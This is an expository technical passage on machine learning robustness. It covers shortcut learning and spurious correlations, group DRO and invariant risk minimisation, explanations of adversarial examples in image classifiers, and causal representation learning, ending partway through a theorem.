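In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the probability that the feature alone gives the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Even the best possible classifier may use a shortcut to some extent, so they measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier would.

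The main experiments gave the intended feature a predictivity of 90 per cent and the shortcut a lower one, but scaled the shortcut up in the input to make it more available. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 85 per cent and 64 times the scale of the intended feature, networks relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so more. In a test with images, the label depended on the colours of a circle and a square. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when the circle was larger, even if its colour was less predictive than the square's. This may help to explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

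Linear models showed little of this bias, although the linear model in the worked example strongly favoured the larger feature. The difference is that both features in that example predicted the label perfectly, so many combinations of weights fitted the data. Each feature in Hermann and colleagues' data was sometimes wrong, which left one best combination of weights that a linear model can reach whatever the scale of the features.

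Predictivity and availability are hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose as the shortcut became more correlated with the label. The measure also missed shortcuts that a network learned later than others.

### Learned but not used

A network that labels birds by the background may have learned nothing about the birds themselves, or it may have learned about them but given that information too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested which was true in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They treated an image network as two parts. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, and the last layer multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to score each label.

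Networks were trained on versions of the Waterbirds dataset and tested on both ordinary images and birds against plain grey. With the usual 95 per cent correlation between bird and background in training, accuracy in the worst group was 73.8 per cent on ordinary images and 93.7 per cent on grey. When every training image followed the correlation, the figures were 38.4 and 94.0 per cent. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5 per cent on the grey test images, so the others had learned to recognise birds almost as well.

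These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, and that could explain the result. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained others from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and an object that was harder to recognise in the bottom half. The bottom object always matched the label. When the digit always matched too, the networks relied on it completely, and their accuracy was 0 per cent in the worst group of test images where the halves disagreed. The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to the outputs of the earlier layers. In the bottom half, it distinguished well between a 7 and a 9 and between a coat and a dress, but not between a car and a truck. When the digit was wrong in 1 per cent of training images, the classifier could distinguish the vehicles too.

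These results qualify those of Shah and colleagues, who tested the networks' answers on data where the simple feature was perfect or nearly so. Networks can fail to learn a complex feature, but this seems to happen only when the shortcut is very reliable and much easier to learn. In less extreme cases, the network often still represents the complex feature, but its last layer gives that feature too little weight.

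That suggests a repair that takes little compute. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers and replaced the last one with a new layer trained on a small set of held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent on Waterbirds, and from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent. Reusing the training images worked less well, probably because the network had memorised the exceptions among them.

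Retraining only the last layer has limits because it changes the weights on existing features but cannot learn new ones. Doing this with stylised images raised an ImageNet network's shape bias from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4 per cent.

### Training with group labels

If developers know the shortcut in advance, they can change what training minimises. Sagawa and colleagues' method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

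minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

For Waterbirds, the groups are the four combinations of bird and background. In the invented animal task, a rule that uses only the background gets every animal on the unusual background wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0 per cent. The shape rule gets 90 per cent in every group, and no other rule has a higher worst-group accuracy. Group DRO would therefore favour the intended rule, but only because somebody had labelled the background of every training image.

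Group DRO also fails if the network can memorise its training data. Once the loss is near zero on every training example, it is near zero on the worst group too, so there is nothing left to improve. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO and ERM both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 per cent on CelebA. They then made the penalty on large weights 1,000 times stronger, so that the network could no longer fit every training example. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7 per cent with group DRO but fell to 37.8 per cent with ERM, which fitted the common groups at the expense of the rare one.

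Rebalancing is simpler. It keeps the average loss but gives every group the same total weight:

minimise over θ: (1/G) Σ_g (average loss in group g)

Here G is the number of groups. Developers can also discard examples until the groups are the same size, which for Waterbirds leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 images. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues found that these methods did about as well as specialised ones (*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, 2021). They also found that group labels mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

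Kirichenko and colleagues report worst-group accuracies for these methods on four datasets. MultiNLI is the language inference dataset called MNLI earlier, where words such as "never" are the shortcut for predicting contradiction. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments to classify as toxic or not.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
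| ERM | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Equal-sized groups | Training and validation | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | – |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation only | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The validation set is the held-out data that developers use to choose settings. Last-layer retraining also uses it to fit weights.

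*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that networks can do worse on some groups even when all groups are the same size and the data have no obvious shortcut, because those groups are harder for the network to learn.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Often nobody knows what the shortcut is, but the data come from several sources, such as different hospitals. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes using the differences between these sources, called environments. If cows stand on grass in 80 per cent of one country's photographs and 90 per cent of another's, the link between cows and grass is unstable, and a model should ignore it.

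They illustrate the idea with a structural causal model in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

X₁ := noise with variance σ²

Y := X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

Suppose σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of Y from both inputs gives X₁ and X₂ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The best prediction from X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both. If someone intervenes to set X₂ to a million, Y does not change, but the two-input rule from the first environment now predicts about 909,000. The prediction from X₁ alone, the cause, stays the same because it doesn't use X₂.

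Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation Φ of the input, and a classifier w on top of it, such that the same w is the best choice in every environment:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), provided that w minimises R_e(w∘Φ) in every environment e

R_e is the expected loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. Because this is hard to solve, the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

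minimise over Φ: Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖² at w = 1]

The penalty is zero in an environment if slightly changing w, which rescales the output, would not reduce the loss there. The method requires each training example to be labeled with its environment, but it doesn't require a description of the shortcut. The shortcut's correlation with the label must also differ between environments, so two random halves of one dataset, which would show the same correlations, are not enough.

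The standard test is Colored MNIST. Each label indicates whether a handwritten digit is below 5, but the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can be at most 75 per cent accurate. Colour matches the label in 80 per cent of images in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, so ERM favours colour over shape. In the test environment, colour matches the label in only 10 per cent of images.

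Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM can fail to find the invariant rule even with unlimited data from each environment. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and d_e others have a relation that changes between environments. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, the invariant rule is the best solution to the IRM problem only if there are more than d_e training environments. With fewer, a solution that uses the changeable features also satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower loss. Images might have thousands of changeable features, and few datasets have that many environments.

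For non-linear mixtures, "The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" constructs a rule that almost satisfies the practical version of IRM and agrees with the invariant rule on nearly all training data. The constructed rule uses the invariant features near the training environments and every feature elsewhere. In a sufficiently different environment it behaves like ERM, and if the changeable correlations reverse strongly enough, it is nearly always wrong.

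This proves that such a rule exists but does not show that training would find it. Arjovsky and colleagues had already said they could not prove a guarantee for the non-linear case, and reported that two environments were often enough in their experiments. The proof still removes the main theoretical reason to expect IRM to work on images.

### A large comparison, and replies to it

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both helped write the IRM paper, ran the most damaging experimental test. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods, including ERM, IRM and group DRO, on seven image datasets with several environments each. They trained 45,900 networks in all, holding out one environment at a time for testing. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point. When they chose settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training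 environments, ERM averaged 67.0 per cent, IRM 66.0 and the best method 67.2.

IRM's advantage over ERM on Colored MNIST depends on which data are used to choose the settings. With validation data from the training environments, ERM scored 52.0 per cent and IRM 51.8. With data from the test environment, ERM scored 58.5 and IRM 70.2. So IRM can reduce the use of colour, but a model that uses colour still scores well on validation data from the training environments. Selecting a model on those data therefore has the same weakness as an i.i.d. test. A developer who doesn't know what the test environment will be can't tune on it.

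Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that their result does not refute earlier work, since the other methods might improve with better tuning. They also doubt that all seven datasets are suitable, because it is unclear why a network trained on photographs should be able to classify cartoons. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises the comparison's protocol for not settling how to treat pretrained weights, which may already contain information about the test environment, and for judging each model on a single test environment.

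*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) argues against averaging results across environments. On Colored MNIST, standard methods do well in the two environments where colour helps and badly in the one where it misleads, and an average hides that failure. Adding a training environment with a reversed colour correlation brought the worst result much closer to the others, which suggests that the choice of environments can matter more than the choice of method. These replies weaken the claim that nothing beats ERM, but they don't show that IRM works reliably on natural images.

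### Scale, pretraining and post-training

Many tests of these remedies use models that are small by current standards. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still evaluates its method with a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA. The networks in the Waterbirds results above were also pretrained, on ImageNet, and still relied on the background, so pretraining alone is not enough to prevent shortcuts.

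Larger models have the same problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 spurious correlations in questions about real images, and even the best models often relied on them. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) helped with correlations absent from that training but reduced overall performance.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares model sizes more directly. The Tülu 3 language models have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and share the same supervised fine-tuning data, a set of example prompts and answers. In that data, certain prompt features happened to occur with certain styles of answer. For instance, the phrase "Write a Python function" went with code that had no introductory sentence. All three models learned such links. The smallest did so most consistently, but the effect did not fall steadily with size.

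Changing the method of post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant, doesn't reliably remove shortcuts either. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with two methods that learn from judgements of which answers are better. A spurious feature accompanied either 10 or 90 per cent of the training data. Models often, but not always, did worse at 90 per cent, and no method was best on every task.

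More specific feedback can remove a shortcut. *Spurious Tool Use* found that a tag in the prompt clearly led an agent to search needlessly when at least 80 per cent of the tagged training examples called for searching, but found little sign of this shortcut at 70 per cent or below. Adding a reward based on whether a tool was necessary almost eliminated the needless searches without reducing accuracy. Like group labels, this reward adds information that the original objective lacked, because someone or something has to judge when a tool is necessary.

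## Adversarial examples and the features behind them

The shortcuts described so far fail when a correlation in the data breaks. An adversarial example, an input changed slightly and deliberately so that a model's prediction becomes wrong, needs no such break. In symbols, a classifier f gives the right label y for an image x, but:

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the budget, the largest size allowed. Researchers mostly measure size with either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single input value, or the ℓ₂ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Digital images usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, which networks receive as numbers from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets every value move by up to eight levels, or about 3 per cent of the range. The definition assumes that no change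 within the budget alters the correct label, so it only makes sense for small budgets.

### Training against the worst case

The usual defence is adversarial training, which replaces the loss on each training image with the highest loss that any allowed change could cause:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

Adversarial training minimises a worst case, as group DRO does, but takes the maximum over changes to each example instead of over groups of examples. This inner maximum has no exact formula for a deep network, so the training algorithm approximates it. It calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the total change back within the budget if it has gone over, and repeats. This is called projected gradient descent (PGD). The algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to lower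 the loss on the altered image.

### The linear explanation

Early explanations blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linear behaviour is enough. Take a classifier that computes a score s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b and chooses a label by the score's sign. A change δ shifts the score by:

s(x + δ) − s(x) = Σ wᵢδᵢ

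If no input may change by more than e, each term is at most e|wᵢ|. It reaches that value when δᵢ is e for a positive weight and −e for a negative one. The largest possible shift is therefore:

e × Σ |wᵢ|

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. If every weight has size 0.1 and e is 8/255, the worst change shifts the score by 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.1, or about 9.6. If each value instead moves by the same amount in a random direction, most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift (its standard deviation) is 8/255 × 0.1 × √3,072, or about 0.17. The worst change therefore shifts the score about 55 times as much as random noise of the same size typically does.

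If the score is the log-odds of a label, a classifier that is 99 per cent confident in that label has a score of 4.6. Random noise would barely affect the score, but the worst change would lower it to −5.0 and the confidence to less than 1 per cent.

Goodfellow and colleagues observed this in a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent when each pixel could change by a quarter of its range. They also attacked deep networks in a single step, changing every pixel by the maximum allowed in the direction that raised the loss. One network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the resulting digits. Adversarial training cut this to 17.9 per cent, whereas training on randomly perturbed digits left it between 86 and 91 per cent, as the calculation above suggests.

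Evidence is mixed on whether deep networks behave linearly enough for this explanation. Many of them are piecewise linear, meaning they apply a different linear formula in each of a huge number of small regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. This refutes the assumption that one linear formula covers both images, but many small pushes could still add up across several regions.

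The linear explanation is also incomplete, because high dimension and linearity aren't enough to make a classifier vulnerable. Suppose that every pixel is +1 in one class of images and −1 in the other. With weights of 0.1, the score is about 307 or −307, and a shift of 9.6 is too small to change the classification. The classifier is vulnerable only when its evidence is weak compared with e × Σ|wᵢ|, as it is when the evidence consists of many faint cues. The linear explanation leaves open why a classifier would rely on such cues.

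### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that classifiers rely on faint cues because those cues really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function g that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

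E[y·g(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change to each image:

E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·g(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but a very small change can reverse its relation to the label.

Suppose that each of an image's 3,072 values averages 0.01 for dogs and −0.01 for cats, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2. The sign of a single value identifies the animal correctly 52 per cent of the time. Averaging all the values reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.0036, so the sign of the average is right 99.7 per cent of the time. But lowering every value by 8/255, or 0.031, changes a typical dog's average from 0.01 to −0.021, which indicates a cat.

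Suppose the only alternative is a visible shape that predicts the label correctly 95 per cent of the time and stays equally reliable under any change within the budget. A developer who could use only one of these features would choose the average to minimise ordinary error and the shape to minimise worst-case error. Choosing the shape would lower accuracy on unaltered images by nearly 5 percentage points. This trade-off is one reason adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy.

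A feature can be non-robust without being a spurious correlation. The average brightness in this example could predict the animal equally well in every future photograph and fail only when someone deliberately alters the image. Whether relying on such features shows that a network lacks a causal representation is a separate question.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To test whether real datasets contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which nearly every label looks wrong to a person. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet. The procedure had four steps:

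1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Give each training image a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule such as "every dog becomes a cat".
3. Change the image within a small budget so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Replace the image's label with the target class.

A dog that still looks like a dog now has the label "cat". The researchers trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels:

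| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10 per cent. The fixed rule is the harder test because visible features consistently point to the wrong class, so a network that learned only from them would label every dog in the test set a cat and score about zero. The fixed rule also addresses an objection to the random version, that small changes might slightly strengthen a robust feature of the target class. Under the fixed rule, such features remain tied to the wrong label.

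The changes in step 3 must therefore have contained patterns that predict the correct labels of ordinary photographs. If they had only exploited quirks of the first network, a second network could not have learned anything from them that worked on new images.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same response in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. They then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was accurate on the standard test set and kept much of its accuracy under attack. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both new networks were trained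 the same way, so the difference came from the data. However, the method still required adversarial training, because they had used an adversarially trained network to make the robust data.

Non-robust features could also explain transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool others. Networks trained on similar data may learn the same faint cues. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50 and relabelled by the fixed rule. Architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained in the ordinary way.

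### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial examples need not contain useful features. He searched for changes that would make one network choose the target class while ten others, trained on the same task, still chose the correct one. This should exclude any pattern that networks generally learn from the data. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, relabelling each class as the next one on the list:

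| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the altered images, test accuracy by the correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the altered images, test accuracy by the shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

His adversarial examples fooled the original network almost as often as standard ones did, but they rarely transferred to other networks. Networks trained on his examples learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

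Nakkiran also devised a task with no fragile features in the data. The images are entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones. It then failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, and became fragile because it went on to memorise the wrong labels.

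Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted that overfitting and high dimension can also produce adversarial examples, and replied that they had never claimed all such examples come from useful features. They argued that fixing these faults would not be enough, because a network without them could still rely on non-robust features. They added that Nakkiran's results support their account of transfer, because new networks learned nothing useful from the examples that did not transfer.

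The two sides therefore agree that both kinds of adversarial example exist, and differ more on emphasis. Engstrom and colleagues say that networks trained under the fixed rule relied on the non-robust features more than the visible ones. Nakkiran found the same for ℓ₂ changes, where test accuracy was 33.2 per cent by the correct labels and 27.3 per cent by the shifted ones. With ℓ∞ changes, the networks relied more on the visible features, and accuracy was 23.7 per cent by the correct labels and 40.4 per cent by the shifted ones. The experiment shows that networks can learn from non-robust features, but which features they rely on more depends on how the researcher makes the changes.

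Eric Wallace raised a different objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019). The new labels match the first network's outputs on the altered images, so the second network may be copying the first, which is called distillation. The reply was that the effect also occurs between different architectures, and that the hypothesis predicts that one network can copy another's useful features. Nakkiran's examples are stronger evidence against the objection, because their labels also matched the first network's outputs nearly every time, yet training on them did not reproduce that network's ability to classify ordinary images.

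### High-dimensional geometry and limited data

Other explanations start from geometry. In a space with many dimensions, even rare errors can be close to almost every input. Suppose that inputs have 3,072 independent, normally distributed values with standard deviation σ, and that a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs. The errors are furthest from the other inputs, on the whole, if they all lie beyond a flat boundary, which would be 2.3σ from the centre. Even then, half of all inputs are within 2.3σ of an error. A typical input is about 55σ from the centre, so a change of roughly 4 per cent of that distance is enough to reach an error.

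This argument applies however the classifier works, but it depends on an assumption about the inputs. Photographs are not random points of this kind, and neighbouring pixels are strongly related. The experiment with robust training data also shows that dimension cannot be the whole explanation, since only one of the two networks was robust even though both had the same input dimension and were tested on the same images.

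Limited data may also cause adversarial examples. A network trained on too few examples, or one that memorises faulty ones, may learn a boundary with sharp bends close to ordinary inputs. Nakkiran's black and white images are a clear case. But overfitting cannot explain the relabelling experiment, because patterns that existed only by chance in the training set would not have helped to classify new photographs.

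### Interference between stored features

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store features. The layers of a network represent an image as a list of numbers, and a feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. Superposition is the storage of more features than the space has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, reading off feature j gives:

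aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all i other than j

Interference is the sum of the small effects that other active features have on a target feature because they overlap with it. It usually stays small because an ordinary image activates few features at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.05, strengthening each one by 0.2 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 to the target. Small effects add up in the same way in the linear explanation, but here they do so among the network's internal features.

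Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. They increased superposition by making the features active less often, and the networks mostly became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition. They could not control superposition in ResNet-18, a real image network, so the evidence there was less direct. They used sparse autoencoders, which are designed to break a layer's activity down into separate features. The autoencoders worked better on more robust networks, which suggests that those networks had less superposition.

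In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted the direction of attacks from the way a network arranges its features. They trained small networks to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in its favour, after the evidence had passed through a narrow layer. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer, the attacks found by PGD closely matched the predicted directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Correlations in the input data could force separately trained networks to arrange their features in the same way, which raised the rate at which attacks transferred between them from 5 to 98 per cent.

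Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10. When the layer before the output had only two dimensions for the ten classes, the predicted and actual patterns of attack correlated at 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation was 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Interference between the classes therefore explains little of that second network's vulnerability, but its earlier layers may have held features in superposition. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

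Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training does not consistently reduce superposition, although it should if superposition were the main cause of adversarial fragility. They estimated how many features each layer effectively represents. Adversarial training increased this number by up to a factor of two on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60 per cent on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose as much as fourfold in late ones. It tended to rise in larger networks and on easier tasks. These findings show that robustness does not always require less superposition. They may still be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's result, since that ResNet-18 classified ImageNet, a much harder task.

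In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect superposition with non-robust features. He gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 weak ones. But the attack's budget was a tenth of the average input's length, more than four times the largest value a weak feature could take. An attack could therefore overwhelm any weak feature, so the design of the data largely guaranteed the result.

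Superposition and non-robust features are best seen as separate causes that can act together. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature might be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it interferes with others. In the invented dog-and-cat example, however, storing the feature differently would not help, because the change to the pixels reverses the average brightness itself.

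### How robust image classifiers are now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. It uses AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and lowers a score if somebody finds a stronger one. CIFAR-100 has the same size of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. In the spring of 2026, the results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 included:

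| Dataset and network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained network from 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, best network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, best network | 75.22% | 42.66% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists a network from 2024 as the best on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, researchers usually test with half the budget, 4/255. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracies of 26 to 64 per cent in that setting, and accuracies of 50 to 84 per cent on unaltered images.

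More training data has contributed to this progress. Two entries from a 2020 paper have the same architecture, but the one trained with extra images has a robust accuracy of 65.87 per cent, compared with 57.14 per cent for the other. The current leader was trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images. Limited data was therefore part of the problem, but even that network fails on more than a quarter of the test images at a perturbation budget small enough that people can still recognise the images easily.

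These scores are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. One entry fell from 75.28 to 73.10 per cent under an attack designed for it, and four published defences on the list score below 2 per cent. The scores also apply only to one kind and size of change. Engstrom and colleagues agree that changes with a small norm are a tiny part of the changes networks should withstand. A high score also does not mean that a network uses the features people use. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), ImageNet classifiers that resist these attacks do not necessarily categorise images as people do.

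## What a causal representation would be, and when robustness requires one

A causal representation describes an input in terms of variables and mechanisms. A mechanism is the process that produces one variable from its direct causes, like a single equation in a structural causal model. To predict the result of an intervention, a network with such a representation would change only the mechanism of the variable being intervened on. Likewise, the hospital calculation replaced the doctors' rule for giving the drug but kept the patients' response to it.

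In that example, somebody had already named the variables. An image classifier receives only pixels, so it would have to find variables such as objects, positions and lighting, as well as the mechanisms that connect them.

### Independent mechanisms

Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate what such a description offers with the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. Altitude affects temperature, but heating the air around a station would not change its altitude. Their principle of independent causal mechanisms holds that changing one mechanism in a system does not change the others, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. For example, if a country builds more of its stations in valleys, air still cools with height in the same way. The variables can still be strongly correlated, as altitude and temperature are.

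The joint distribution of A and T can be split in two ways:

P(A, T) = P(A) P(T|A)

P(A, T) = P(T) P(A|T)

Both are correct, but only the first follows the direction of causation. Suppose that stations are either high or low and either cold or mild, and that two countries differ only in how many of their stations are high. With invented numbers:

| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
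| P(high) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| P(cold given high) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(cold given low) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| P(cold) | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| P(high given cold) | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| P(high given mild) | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The first three rows describe each country in the causal direction, and only one of them changes. The last three contain the same information in the other direction, and all of them change.

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which generalises this, is that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms. This is an empirical claim, and a change that altered every mechanism at once would be an exception. Where the hypothesis holds, a causal model has less to relearn. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) calls this one of the main arguments for the efficiency of causal modelling. For models of one cause and one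 effect, *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) shows that the causal model adapts much faster when the intervention is on the cause, as in the table.

### Finding the variables

Unlabelled images do not in general reveal which variables produced them. Suppose a program draws discs from two independent numbers, z₁ for position and z₂ for size, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define:

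u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These are also independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. A second program could pick u₁ and u₂ at random, convert them back into a position and a size, and produce the same distribution of images. But changing u₁ alone would both move and resize the disc. Someone who sees only the images can't tell which pair of variables the program used.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any two or more independent continuous variables, infinitely many alternative sets of variables fit the data equally well, and every new variable in these sets depends on every old one. The proof doesn't cover variables that depend on each other, though they expect a similar result for those.

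An algorithm could still succeed if its built-in preferences happened to suit the data. To test whether existing methods succeed, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets with known variables. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels, and the random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method.

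Extra information can distinguish between the two descriptions. Suppose a second set of images differs only in the variance of the discs' size, which is now 4. Only one distribution has changed in terms of z₁ and z₂, whereas u₁ and u₂ both now have variance 2.5 and a correlation of −0.6. An algorithm that selects the description with the fewest changes would therefore choose z₁ and z₂. Invariant risk minimisation also compares environments, but it is designed to find a stable predictor, not to recover all the variables.

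Actions and time can help in a similar way. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) proves recovery results for cases where each observed action affects only a few hidden variables, or where each hidden variable depends on only a few earlier ones. *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (2024) describes work that uses interventions to recover hidden variables when all the relationships are linear. Its own method is meant only to identify which hidden variables' mechanisms have changed, without reconstructing the whole graph.

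### The Richens–Everitt theorem

These results concern what data can reveal, but Richens and Everitt (2024) started from an agent's behaviour. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, they proved that an agent that copes well with a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

In their setting, an agent observes some variables and makes one decision. It then receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. A classifier fits this description if the decision is the predicted label and the utility is minus the loss. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing, and its regret is the expected utility it misses out on:

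regret = E[U] under the best policy − E[U] under the agent's policy

The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends on no other variable, such as setting it to a constant or adding 2 to it. The class also includes random mixtures, such as making one change with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. It includes masking too, which hides some of the agent's inputs. The agent is told which shift has occurred and responds with a policy.

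Suppose its regret is at most δ under every shift in this class. Then, for almost all environments that meet the theorem's assumptions, someone who knows the utility function can work out an approximate causal model from the agent's policies alone. The model covers every variable that affects the utility, and each of its conditional probabilities P′ is close to the true one:

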